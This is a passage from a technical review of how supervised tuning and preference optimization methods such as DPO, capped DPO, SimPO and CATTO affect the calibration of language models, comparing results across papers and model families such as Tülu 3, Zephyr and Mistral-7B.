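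They also used LoRA for the RLHF run, and their instruction-tuning experiments show that LoRA barely changes calibration, even on data that visibly harms it under full fine-tuning. The comparison between a harmful instruction-tuning stage and a harmless RLHF stage is therefore partly a comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA. The learning rate in the RLHF run was also low, at 0.000014, about a twentieth of the 0.0003 they used for instruction tuning with LoRA, although learning rates are not directly comparable between PPO and supervised training. The experiment shows that one light RLHF run did no visible damage to an already tuned model, but it is weak evidence about RLHF with full fine-tuning or a larger KL budget.

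### Later tests of supervised tuning on its own

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, confirmed that supervised tuning can harm calibration without any preference training. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who wrote *The Alignment Paradox*.) They tuned several base models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the model to give the next token in the example a probability of 100%. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 lowers that target to about 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the vocabulary. These are their ECEs on MMLU, with the label-smoothed results in brackets.

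| Model | Alpaca | Tülu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 (0.094) | 0.096 (0.028) | 0.071 (0.014) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 (0.073) | 0.050 (0.012) | 0.038 (0.016) |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 (0.125) | 0.341 (0.020) | 0.353 (0.016) |

Without smoothing, ECE ranged from 0.038 to 0.353, so the starting point for preference training varies widely with the model and the dataset. Alpaca was again the worst dataset for the two larger models. Label smoothing lowered ECE in every case and changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, which suggests that developers could avoid much of the miscalibration without changing β. But Huang, Lu and Zeng stopped after supervised tuning, so it is unclear whether the benefit would persist after DPO.

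The paper's table omits the base models, but its plots show that instruction-tuned models are more overconfident than base models. The table also gives identical results for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B on HellaSwag, another multiple-choice test, after tuning on Alpaca. This is probably a copying error, and it does not affect the MMLU figures.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also found that supervised tuning harms calibration and that label smoothing reduces the harm. However, two of its base models had ECEs of 0.150 and 0.143 in some tests before tuning. The view depends on the base model being well calibrated, which is not always true outside English.

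Mistral-7B may be the best evidence for this view. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), public descriptions of the instruction-tuned version 0.3 mention supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Huang and colleagues tested this version on their 22,267 factual questions and found an ECE of 0.378, compared with 0.097 for the base model. LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose post-training included a preference stage, had a lower ECE, 0.262. If the public descriptions are complete, supervised tuning alone can produce as much miscalibration as a full post-training pipeline.

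The same paper contains a DPO run that appears to start from this Mistral model. The starting checkpoint made 1,615 high-confidence errors, and one epoch of DPO raised the count to 1,630, although later epochs did more harm. The small increase in the first epoch fits the view that most of the damage came before DPO.

The size of the effect in Mistral-7B is uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. Both show a large rise in ECE, but accuracy falls by 11 percentage points in the main table and rises by 10 to 15 points in a breakdown by dataset. In that breakdown, ECE rises from 0.045 to 0.312 on PopQA and from 0.036 to 0.243 on TriviaQA, the two datasets the questions come from.

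The test without the template showed that the chat format also contributes to the effect in this model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite related work in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user supplied it. A developer could therefore attribute overconfidence to the weights alone when it partly depends on how the conversation is laid out.

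### Stage-by-stage measurements in Tülu 3

Huang and colleagues compared training stages using Tülu 3, a line of open models built on Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. These checkpoints can show how much each stage contributed, which a single pair of base and tuned models cannot. The stages are, in order, supervised tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check determines whether each answer is correct. Average answer length stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens throughout, so it should hardly affect the comparison.

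The last row in the table below comes from their counts of right and wrong high-confidence answers.

| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence errors | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| First-token entropy (nats) | 3.625 | 2.818 | 2.150 | 1.936 |
| First-token margin | 1.256 | 1.465 | 1.776 | 2.024 |
| Share of high-confidence answers that are wrong | 4.2% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 13.5% |

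Each stage's share of the total change depends on the measure. First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible first tokens of the answer, and the first-token margin is the logit gap between the two most likely first tokens.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence errors | 25% | 46% | 29% |
| First-token entropy | 48% | 40% | 13% |
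| First-token margin | 27% | 40% | 32% |
| Share of high-confidence answers that are wrong | 42% | 38% | 20% |

Supervised tuning doesn't account for more than half of the change on any of these measures. It does if the increase in errors is measured as a ratio instead of a difference, since supervised tuning multiplied errors by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4. But supervised tuning started from only 63 errors, so a modest absolute increase produced a large ratio.

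The share of high-confidence answers that are wrong is the closest of these measures to calibration. A well-calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence. The base model meets that standard and the SFT model does not, so calibration at high confidence had already failed before preference training. DPO then raised the error rate by almost as much as SFT had. It also increased the share of questions answered with high confidence from 14% to 24%, so the higher error rate applied to more answers.

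Supervised tuning's share of the damage is largest when measured by entropy, but entropy is a less direct measure of calibration. The base model's entropy of 3.625 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 38 tokens. Some of that uncertainty may be about how to begin the answer rather than which answer is right. A model that learns to reply with just a name will have lower entropy even if the relative probabilities it assigns to possible answers have not changed. Entropy also falls when a model becomes more certain of correct answers, which need not harm calibration.

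Repeated passes over a narrow dataset, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, are a more plausible cause of the fall in entropy during supervised tuning than the cross-entropy loss. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to this loss, which penalizes a model for spreading its probability over many tokens. But pretraining uses the same loss, and the base model still had high entropy afterward, so the loss cannot be the whole explanation.

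The Tülu 3 results also do not separate the effect of the type of training from that of the amount. The supervised stage used about 940,000 examples, and the later stages used different data and settings. Huang and colleagues do not report ECE for each stage or how far each stage moved the model in KL. The DPO stage might have contributed less with a larger β or a shorter run, so the percentages may not hold for other training recipes.

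OLMo-2, a second open line of models, shows a similar division on a different task. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested whether models could produce answers at specified frequencies. It measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the model's. The distance was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Supervised tuning accounts for 41% of the increase, DPO for 44% and RLVR for 15%. The test measures sampling, not whether confidence matches accuracy, but the result makes it less likely that the roughly equal contributions of supervised tuning and DPO are peculiar to Tülu 3.

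The same paper found that further pretraining on text without instructions did not degrade a model's sampling, while instruction tuning of the same base model did. This suggests that the harm comes from instruction data rather than from any drift away from the base model. The comparison would be stronger if both kinds of training had moved the model equally far.

### Longer answers in the Zephyr models

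Huang and colleagues also tested Zephyr, which takes Mistral-7B through supervised tuning and then DPO. First-token entropy fell from 3.148 nats to 1.981 after supervised tuning and to 0.698 after DPO, so supervised tuning again accounts for 48% of the fall. The other measures worsened only during DPO. The first-token margin shrank from 1.586 to 1.466 during supervised tuning, then rose to 3.847 during DPO. High-confidence errors fell from 186 to 13, then rose to 655.

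The fall to 13 errors does not show that supervised tuning made the model more cautious, because its answers also became longer. The base model's answers were about 3 tokens long, while the SFT model's averaged 9.6 tokens when right and 12.5 when wrong. In a full sentence, words such as "The" and "official" may have probabilities of only 0.70 to 0.85 because the model could have phrased the sentence differently. These lower probabilities pull the geometric mean below 0.95 even when the model gives the name a probability near 1. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 high-confidence errors and the base model made 1,341. That 10% increase is much smaller than the fourfold increase in Tülu 3, and the difference in answer length still affects this comparison.

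The DPO model wrote even longer answers, averaging 29 tokens when right and 41 when wrong, so the large rise in errors from SFT to DPO again reflects both confidence and style. Huang and colleagues use the first token to avoid this problem, since its probability does not depend on the answer's length. But if the model answers in a sentence, the first token may just be "The". Low entropy there means that the sentence's opening is predictable, but the model may still spread its probability across several answers.

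In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a measure that largely avoids this difficulty. They sampled 50 responses to each question and had another language model group those that gave the same answer, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted together. The tested model's confidence was the share of its responses in the largest group. They compared base Mistral-7B with an SFT model and a DPO model from the Zephyr family, though not the checkpoints that Huang and colleagues used.

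The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the SFT and base models were better calibrated. This is the most direct evidence against the view, because the measure is based on the answer instead of its wording and the three models share a lineage. However, Nakkiran and colleagues compare the stages only in a chart, and only for one model family. They also included five worked examples in every prompt, which may have helped the SFT model by showing it the expected answer format.

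Nakkiran and colleagues expect supervised tuning to preserve calibration because cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities, but only on questions like those in the training data. Consistent with this, *Know When You're Wrong* reports that supervised tuning produced well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B when the model was trained on labelled answers to the kinds of question later used to test it. Zhu and colleagues, and Huang, Lu and Zeng, tuned their models on general instructions and tested them on other tasks, where the theory does not predict that calibration will be preserved.

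The view therefore holds for only some recipes. Supervised tuning seems to account for nearly all the overconfidence in Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, between a quarter and a half of the change in Tülu 3, and little in the Zephyr models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. A developer can tell which case applies by measuring the SFT checkpoint's calibration before preference training. If that checkpoint is already badly overconfident, raising β will leave most of the problem in place, and changing the instruction data, the number of epochs or the label smoothing is more promising.

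## The view that the form of the training objective matters more than the amount of drift

One view is that calibration depends on drift, meaning how far training moves the model from its reference. A rival view is that two runs can end equally far from the reference and still differ in calibration, because the training objective determines which answers gain probability and which lose it.

Suppose the reference model gives each of five names, A to E, a probability of 0.20 on a large set of questions, and each name is right on 20% of them. One training run nearly eliminates B and raises the other four names to 0.25. Another run raises A to 0.50 and lowers the other four to 0.125. Both runs move the model 0.22 nats from the reference, but the first leaves it overconfident by 0.05 and the second by 0.30.

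In this example, the preference margin is no better a guide to calibration than KL. If annotators preferred A to B, and the run that eliminated B reduced B's probability to one in a million, that run has a margin of 12.4 nats. The run that raised A has a margin of only 1.4 nats but is much worse calibrated.

### A gradient that shrinks but never reaches zero

Huang and colleagues blame the DPO loss because it has no point at which a pair counts as finished. For a single pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to the preference margin is

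$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The logistic function is above zero for every finite input, so gradient descent on the pair keeps pushing the margin up, however large it already is. But the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, its size falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.01 at a margin of 22 nats and 0.001 at 46 nats. If training could adjust the margin directly at a fixed learning rate, each doubling of the number of steps would eventually add only about 7 nats.

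Supervised tuning has a similar gradient. Its size for the target token's logit is one minus that token's probability, which also stays above zero. Supervised training settles at moderate probabilities when different examples continue the same text in different ways, because their gradients cancel. DPO would settle too if annotators disagreed about the same pair. With a fraction $p$ of them choosing $y_w$, the average gradient is

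$$-\beta\,\bigl[p - \sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr]$$

When a pair has labels in both directions, the gradient of the DPO loss averaged over those labels is zero at a finite margin. But preference datasets usually record one verdict per pair, so no opposing label limits the margin. The margin's unlimited growth therefore comes from the loss combined with one-sided labels.

### From the preference margin to confidence about facts

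A growing preference margin matters for calibration only if it makes the model more confident in its answers. Huang and colleagues claim in their Theorem 1 that it does when a training pair is about something the reference model doesn't know, so that both responses start with about the same small probability. They argue that gradient descent drives the preference margin to infinity, and that this forces the first-token margin to infinity and the first-token entropy to zero.

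The second step does not follow. In the example with five names, a run can increase the preference margin without limit by making B less and less likely. The other four names remain tied, so the first-token margin stays at zero and the entropy falls only from 1.61 to 1.39 nats.

The step holds in the special case where each response is a single token and training adjusts the logits directly. DPO then raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, so half of the preference margin becomes A's lead over C, D and E. But responses in preference data are usually much longer. When both responses begin with the same token, their gradients at that position cancel, and the margin has to grow through later tokens. The margin can also grow while the preferred response loses probability, as often happens in the work that *MaPPO* reviews.

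The proof also assumes a reference model that spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary. For Mistral-7B, which has 32,768 tokens, that would be an entropy of 10.4 nats, but Huang and colleagues measured an average first-token entropy of 0.907 nats in the instruction-tuned version before DPO. Their experiment with Qwen3-8B also fits the theorem poorly. That model started closer to the assumption, with an entropy of 1.65 nats, but its first-token margin showed no runaway growth under DPO.

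The biggest gap is that the theorem applies only to training pairs. Huang and colleagues trained on 3,000 preference pairs, and their check for overlapping text found only one of the 22,267 test questions in them. Training can change the model's answers to the other 22,266 only because all questions share the same weights, and the theorem doesn't cover that effect. They also cite a corollary that ECE must rise, but the appendix section they refer to instead proves a result about a decoding method.

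They do have some evidence of a link. They ran DPO on the same Mistral model with pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, and with pairs from Anthropic HH. The margins on training pairs peaked at 36.7 with UltraFeedback and 9.0 with Anthropic HH. On the factual questions, the first-token margin rose from 3.61 to 3.90 with UltraFeedback and to 3.67 with Anthropic HH, while ECE rose from 0.357 to 0.377 and 0.362. The run with larger preference margins therefore also had larger first-token margins and worse calibration. But high-confidence errors rose more with Anthropic HH, from 1,615 to 1,718, than with UltraFeedback, where they reached 1,630. The effect of the margin also can't be separated from that of drift using two runs on different data, since the run with larger margins probably drifted further.

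### The squeezing effect

A better candidate for the missing link is the effect on the remaining answers when training lowers the probability of an unlikely one. In the peer-reviewed paper *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. They use the term "squeezing effect" when explaining why running DPO for too long makes even the preferred responses less likely.

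The effect follows from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. Consider a position in the rejected response after it has diverged from the preferred one. A gradient step that lowers the rejected token $l$ changes the logits by

$$\delta z_l = -s\,\bigl(1-\pi(l)\bigr), \qquad \delta z_v = s\,\pi(v) \;\text{ for every other token } v$$

where $s$ is the learning rate times βσ(−βΔ). Every other token's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has, so the likeliest token gains the most. With $s$ = 1, chosen large to make the effect visible, a single step has the following result.

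| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.600 | +0.600 | 0.680 |
| Second | 0.300 | +0.300 | 0.252 |
| Third | 0.099 | +0.099 | 0.068 |
| Rejected | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.0002 |

The rejected token's probability could fall by at most 0.001, but the most likely token's probability rose by 0.080, almost all of it taken from the other plausible tokens. The model became more confident in the most likely token even though the training pair contained no evidence for it at this position.

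If the other tokens were equally likely, their logits would all rise by the same amount, so none would become more likely than the rest. Squeezing therefore requires a model that already gives one of these tokens a higher probability than the others, and it is weak in the near-uniform case that Theorem 1 describes.

The non-vanishing gradient matters here for a different reason from the one Huang and colleagues give. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses the model already considers unlikely. DPO gives such pairs little weight, but often still too much to suppress the gradient from the rejected response. A pair the model has already learned can therefore keep sharpening the model's predictions.

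Squeezing does not directly raise the first-token margin on the training pairs themselves. Both responses follow the same prompt, so at the first token the proportional terms from the preferred and rejected responses cancel. The effect arises at later tokens and has to reach factual questions through shared weights. Ren and Sutherland's framework describes that transfer. For a small step, it approximates the change in a test prediction as a product of three factors:

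$$\delta \ln \pi(y \mid x_{\text{test}}) \;\approx\; -\eta\; A(x_{\text{test}})\; K(x_{\text{test}}, x_{\text{train}})\; G(x_{\text{train}})$$

Here η is the learning rate, $G$ is the gradient of the loss at the training example's logits, $K$ measures how strongly a weight update on one input affects the other, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a decomposition of this kind for DPO. Squeezing could explain overconfidence about facts only if updates on chat prompts affect short factual questions strongly enough (a large enough $K$) and also shift probability toward the most likely token on those questions.

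*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) indirectly supports such a transfer. It splits the DPO loss into a part that raises the probability of preferred responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The second part had no clear effect on the model's final behavior on inputs like the training data, but it shaped outputs on unfamiliar inputs later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalize better than supervised tuning, so removing the gradient on rejected responses could make generalization worse. It did not test whether outputs on unfamiliar inputs became overconfident.

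*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* also hypothesizes that fine-tuned models may answer one question with facts or phrases learned for another. This would produce wrong answers as well as sharper probabilities, which could help explain why accuracy often falls along with calibration.

### Capping the preference margin

If the endless gradient is to blame, a loss that stops at some margin should do less harm. Huang and colleagues cap the margin in the DPO loss, with a lower cap when the reference model is uncertain:

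$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ln\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M_{\max})\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln|V|}\right)$$

$H_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's first-token entropy, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $M_0$ and γ are constants. Once βΔ reaches the cap, the pair's gradient is zero. $M_0$ is 3.8 and γ is 1 in the main text, but they are 3.0 and 2 in the appendix. With the appendix values, an entropy of 0.907 nats gives a cap of 2.5, so at β = 0.1 training on that pair stops at a preference margin of 25 nats.

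Huang and colleagues compared the capped loss with plain DPO and SimPO, using each to train the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B for one epoch on the 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO uses no reference model. It compares the average log probability per token of the two responses and trains the model toward a fixed gap between them. Its gradient also stays above zero even after the model reaches that gap. The mean confidence in the table below is calculated as accuracy plus ECE, which is correct if the model is overconfident in every bin.

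| Model | ECE | Accuracy | Mean confidence | First-token margin | First-token entropy (nats) | High-confidence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.3569 | 47.8% | 83.5% | 3.609 | 0.907 | 1,615 |
| Capped DPO | 0.3608 | 47.7% | 83.8% | 3.698 | 0.876 | 1,580 |
| DPO | 0.3777 | 47.1% | 84.9% | 3.916 | 0.796 | 1,641 |
| SimPO | 0.3896 | 45.4% | 84.4% | 3.799 | 0.986 | 1,687 |

Capping the margin removed about four fifths of the increase in ECE that plain DPO caused. All three increases were small compared with the reference model's own ECE of 0.357, as one would expect if most of the loss of calibration happened before preference training.

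SimPO had the worst ECE, mainly because it lost accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, which accounts for about three quarters of its increase in ECE, whereas lower accuracy accounts for only a third of DPO's increase. SimPO also raised mean confidence less than DPO did, and it increased first-token entropy. Huang and colleagues take SimPO's result as evidence that a reference model limits overconfidence, but their figures fit better with the idea that it helps preserve factual accuracy.

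The cap's dependence on entropy may contribute little. Because the formula divides entropy by ln|V|, or 10.4, the cap falls only from 3.0 to 2.0 as entropy rises from 0 to 2 nats. In a smaller test on 2,000 questions, plain DPO raised ECE from 0.332 to 0.360, while a fixed cap limited it to 0.343 and the default entropy-based cap limited it to 0.340. The results for the two caps are too close to rank on so few questions.

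The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's results conflict. Another of its tables lists ECEs of 0.282 for DPO and 0.279 for capped DPO after one epoch of what appears to be the same training, a benefit of 0.003 rather than 0.017. Huang and colleagues also write that margins stay below the cap during a single epoch. That would make the two losses identical, so the runs should not have differed as much as they did in the table above.

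The cap also applies to βΔ on training pairs, not to the first-token margin on factual questions, so the formula does not guarantee good calibration on those questions. With the cap, ECE stayed near 0.362 at all three values of β that Huang and colleagues tried. It still rose when they trained for ten epochs, though more slowly than under plain DPO. With Qwen3-8B, the capped version made about 3% more high-confidence errors than plain DPO.

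### Adding a calibration term to the loss

A cap limits what DPO does without telling the model which answers are right. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, instead add a term based on correctness. At each token, let $c$ be the probability of the model's top choice, $p_{y^*}$ the probability of the correct token, and $p_{\bar y}$ the probability of its strongest competitor. The added loss is

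$$\tilde z\,(1-c) + (1-\tilde z)\,c, \qquad \tilde z = \sigma\bigl(p_{y^*} - p_{\bar y}\bigr)$$

averaged over the tokens of the response. The quantity $\tilde z$ is a smooth stand-in for whether the top choice is right. Parikh and colleagues apply the term to both responses in each pair, with $1-\tilde z$ in place of $\tilde z$ for the rejected one, and add the result to the DPO loss with a weight λ.

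They justify this loss by saying that the best solution matches confidence to the probability of being right, but for a fixed $\tilde z$ the loss is linear in $c$, so its minimum is at 0 or 1. For example, if $\tilde z$ is 0.6, the loss is 0.48 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 at a confidence of 1. In practice, the term rewards confidence where the model favours the correct token and penalizes it where the model favours a wrong one. This can still improve calibration, but the theory does not guarantee it.

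Parikh and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, training and testing on each of five datasets in turn. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another in SNLI and ANLI, answered multiple-choice questions in CommonsenseQA, and judged responses in TL;DR and Reward Bench 2. They reasoned step by step before giving a label. The ECEs below are averages over five random splits.

| Dataset | SFT | DPO | DPO with CATTO |
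|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.151 |
| SNLI | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| ANLI | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.225 |
| TL;DR | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.260 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.233 |

Compared with DPO, CATTO lowered ECE by between 0.022 and 0.076 and changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +3.2 percentage points. But DPO itself had done little harm to calibration, since it raised ECE noticeably only on SNLI and lowered it on Reward Bench 2. Most of the miscalibration that CATTO removed was already present after supervised tuning, so these results do not show that CATTO prevents damage from preference training.

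DPO did more harm when Parikh and colleagues trained on MMLU and tested on the same five datasets. It raised ECE on four of them, by up to 0.059, and CATTO's ECEs were 0.015 to 0.104 lower than DPO's. However, accuracy after DPO was only 16% to 40%, so the model had barely learned the tasks. The work is a preprint and covers one small model.

### A stronger penalty than KL

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that KL is too weak a constraint to prevent reward overoptimization, in which a model's responses get worse because it exploits errors in what it has learned about people's preferences. The paper proposes chi-squared preference optimization, which changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model.

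The argument concerns responses that are rare under the reference model. If $u$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference, then KL is the average of ln $u$ over the trained model's responses, and chi-squared divergence is the average of $u - 1$ over the same responses. If a response has a probability of one in a thousand under the reference and the trained model produces it almost every time, KL is about 6.9 nats but chi-squared divergence is about 999. Preference data contain little information about such responses, so a model can rely heavily on a mistaken reward while its KL remains modest.

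Wang and colleagues could not use chi-squared divergence on its own in their generalized version of DPO. Their derivation works only for penalties whose slope becomes infinite as a response's probability approaches zero, and the slope of chi-squared divergence stays finite. Chi-squared preference optimization solves this by adding KL to the penalty. The resulting loss is DPO's with $u$ + ln $u$ in place of ln $u$ for each response.

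This argument for a stronger penalty is about response quality, not calibration, and the benefit may not carry over to short factual answers. If the reference already gives an answer a probability of 0.60, $u$ cannot exceed 1.67, so the chi-squared term adds little penalty. In the earlier two-answer example, the optimum at β = 0.1 under the combined penalty gives A a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.92 under KL alone. But drift also falls, from 0.26 to 0.11 nats, and an ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.18 would produce the same model.

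### Whether these methods work by reducing drift

A defender of the drift view can explain the capped loss in the same way. Capping the margin ends training early on pairs that the model has already learned, so it probably leaves the model closer to the reference. SimPO has no reference model to limit drift, so it may have drifted further than the other two. If this is right, a developer could get the benefit of the cap by raising β or stopping training sooner.

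Wang and colleagues' experiments show that changing the loss can also change how much a model learns, which makes the two effects hard to separate. With ordinary (reverse) KL, their Pythia model ranked 67.2% of response pairs correctly and its outputs had an entropy of 12.25. With forward KL, which swaps the two models in the formula, entropy rose to 13.01, but the model ranked only 54.3% of pairs correctly, not far above chance. The forward KL model may have kept its diversity largely because it learned less.

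Only a comparison at equal KL could separate the two explanations, and none of these experiments includes one. Huang and colleagues report no KL values, and Parikh and colleagues give none alongside their calibration results. Wang and colleagues plot ECE only against training steps. The comparison would have to measure KL on the questions used to test calibration, not on chat prompts.

Even without KL values, an ECE below the reference model's shows that a method did more than reduce drift, since a model that never moved would keep the reference's ECE. CATTO achieves a lower ECE than the reference on all five datasets, whether Parikh and colleagues trained on the same dataset or on MMLU. The capped loss has an ECE of 0.3608, slightly above the reference's 0.3569. It did reduce high-confidence errors from the reference's 1,615 to 1,580, but plain DPO with β at 0.2 also reduced them, to 1,595.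 The evidence that the form of the objective matters is therefore much stronger for a loss that includes information about correctness than for one that only limits the preference margin.

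## Whether calibration decays gradually or abruptly as training continues

A developer who wants to stop preference training before calibration gets too bad needs to know whether the decline is gradual or abrupt. If ECE rises steadily, a few measurements are enough to estimate roughly what it will be after the next epoch, but if it jumps, a model that looks acceptable at one checkpoint may be much worse a hundred steps later. In the longest record of factual calibration under DPO, from Huang and colleagues, the decline looks gradual. The evidence for abrupt change comes from measurements of other quantities and from experiments that varied β instead of training for longer.

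### Ten epochs of DPO on Mistral-7B

Huang and colleagues also ran DPO on the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B for ten epochs and tested six checkpoints on the same factual questions as before. An epoch takes 187 steps in their standard set-up. Mean confidence in the table below is again accuracy plus ECE.

| Epoch | ECE | Accuracy | Mean confidence | First-token margin | High-confidence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
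| 1 | 0.282 | 47.6% | 75.8% | 3.61 | 1,630 |
| 2 | 0.301 | 47.2% | 77.3% | 3.75 | 1,745 |
| 3 | 0.324 | 46.8% | 79.2% | 3.92 | 1,890 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 45.8% | 81.2% | 4.12 | 2,045 |
| 8 | 0.391 | 43.8% | 82.9% | 4.38 | 2,409 |
| 10 | 0.410 | 42.9% | 83.9% | 4.51 | 2,137 |

ECE rises at every checkpoint without a sudden step, by about 0.02 per epoch up to epoch 3 and about 0.01 per epoch by the end. Some slowing is expected because the DPO gradient on a pair shrinks as its preference margin grows, but the rise slows less than this alone would suggest. If ECE followed the logarithmic growth of the margin, each doubling of training length would add the same amount. Instead, going from one epoch to two added 0.019, and going from five to ten added 0.056.

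ECE rose by 0.128 in total, 0.047 from lost accuracy and 0.081 from higher confidence. Higher confidence accounted for about four fifths of the rise between epochs 1 and 3, but slightly less than half between epochs 5 and 10, when lost accuracy accounted for the rest. Confidence grew more slowly as training continued, while the drop in accuracy sped up from 0.4 percentage points per epoch at first to nearly 0.6 in the second half of the run. General benchmarks showed little sign of either change, since the MMLU score after ten epochs was less than one point below the baseline.

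The number of high-confidence errors peaked at epoch 8 and then fell by 272, while ECE kept rising. The two measures can diverge because the count includes only wrong answers above 0.95 confidence, whereas ECE averages over all answers. If 272 errors slip from 0.96 to 0.94, the count falls by 272, but mean confidence over the whole test falls by only 0.0002. If about 760 other answers rise from 0.60 to 0.90, the count doesn't change, but mean confidence rises by 0.010, which matches the actual increase between epochs 8 and 10. The model also got about 200 more questions wrong over those two epochs, which raises ECE whatever their confidence. A developer who tracked only high-confidence errors would have wrongly concluded that calibration was improving.

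The count may also have jumped earlier in the run. A second table in the paper lists error rates for what appears to be the same training. These imply 1,683, 2,046 and 2,231 errors at epochs 2, 3 and 5, where the first table gives 1,745, 1,890 and 2,045. The tables agree to within one error at epochs 1, 8 and 10. In the first table, the count rises by 115 in the second epoch and 145 in the third. In the second table, it rises by 53 and then by 363, which is almost half of the whole increase up to the peak. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Since the first table fits a steady decline and the second an abrupt one, these counts can't settle which occurred.

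### The same run with a capped margin

Huang and colleagues ran the same ten epochs with their capped loss, which stops pushing on a pair once its margin reaches a limit.

| Epoch | ECE | Accuracy | Mean confidence | First-token margin | High-confidence errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 | 47.6% | 75.5% | 3.60 | 1,591 |
| 2 | 0.285 | 47.6% | 76.1% | 3.68 | 1,605 |
| 3 | 0.291 | 47.5% | 76.6% | 3.71 | 1,612 |
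| 5 | 0.298 | 47.5% | 77.3% | 3.74 | 1,610 |
| 8 | 0.332 | 47.6% | 80.8% | 3.78 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 0.363 | 47.6% | 83.9% | 3.77 | 1,480 |

After ten epochs, the capped and plain DPO models have the same mean confidence, about 84%. The capped model's ECE is 0.047 lower, and its accuracy is exactly 4.7 percentage points higher. The cap has therefore protected the model's factual accuracy without making it less confident on average by the end of the run, though it did delay the rise in confidence. At epoch 5, the capped model's mean confidence was 3.9 points lower than the plain DPO model's, which accounted for most of its advantage in ECE.

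These results weaken the claim that the cap preserves calibration. ECE rose by 0.084 with the cap and 0.128 without it, so the cap prevented about a third of the increase. The capped model's loss of calibration also sped up after epoch 5, while plain DPO's slowed. From epoch 5 to epoch 10, ECE rose by 0.065 with the cap and 0.056 under plain DPO. The cap is still useful, because at epoch 10 the capped model gave more correct answers and made 657 fewer high-confidence errors than the plain DPO model.

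The late rise in ECE under the cap is also hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' explanation for overconfidence. In the plain DPO run, ECE and the first-token margin move almost together, with ECE rising by about 0.014 for every 0.1 of margin. In the capped run, ECE rose by 0.065 after epoch 5, while the first-token margin rose by only 0.03 and accuracy stayed level. To account for this, the later tokens of the answers would have to raise mean confidence by more than six points. But in their theory, those tokens are nearly certain from the start, which would leave little room for such a rise.

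A more likely explanation is that the first rows of these tables come from a different series than the last rows. The conflicting one-epoch results therefore affect the shape of the curve as well as the comparison between the two losses. Elsewhere in the paper, the starting checkpoint has an ECE of 0.357 and a first-token margin of 3.609, and ECE after one epoch is about 0.377 under plain DPO and 0.361 under the cap. The ten-epoch table lists almost the same margin as the starting checkpoint, 3.61, for the model after one epoch of DPO. If the table's ECE of 0.282 for that model were also right, the first epoch would have lowered ECE by 0.075, but the paper's other one-epoch results show an increase.

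ECE changes differently from the higher starting values. Under the cap, it stays almost flat, going from 0.361 at epoch 1 to 0.363 at epoch 10, as expected from the flat first-token margin. Under plain DPO, it rises by 0.021 in the first epoch and by 0.032 over the next nine, so the first epoch's rise is about six times the average rise in a later epoch. The contributions of confidence and accuracy also differ. Mean confidence is 83.5% at the starting checkpoint and 83.9% after ten epochs, so lost accuracy accounts for more than nine tenths of the total ECE rise of 0.053.

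In both sets of figures, ECE is higher after ten epochs than before training, and the capped model's final ECE is lower by the same amount as its accuracy is higher. How much of the rise in ECE reflects growing confidence, and whether most of it happens early, depends on which first-epoch values are correct.

### Longer training in other models

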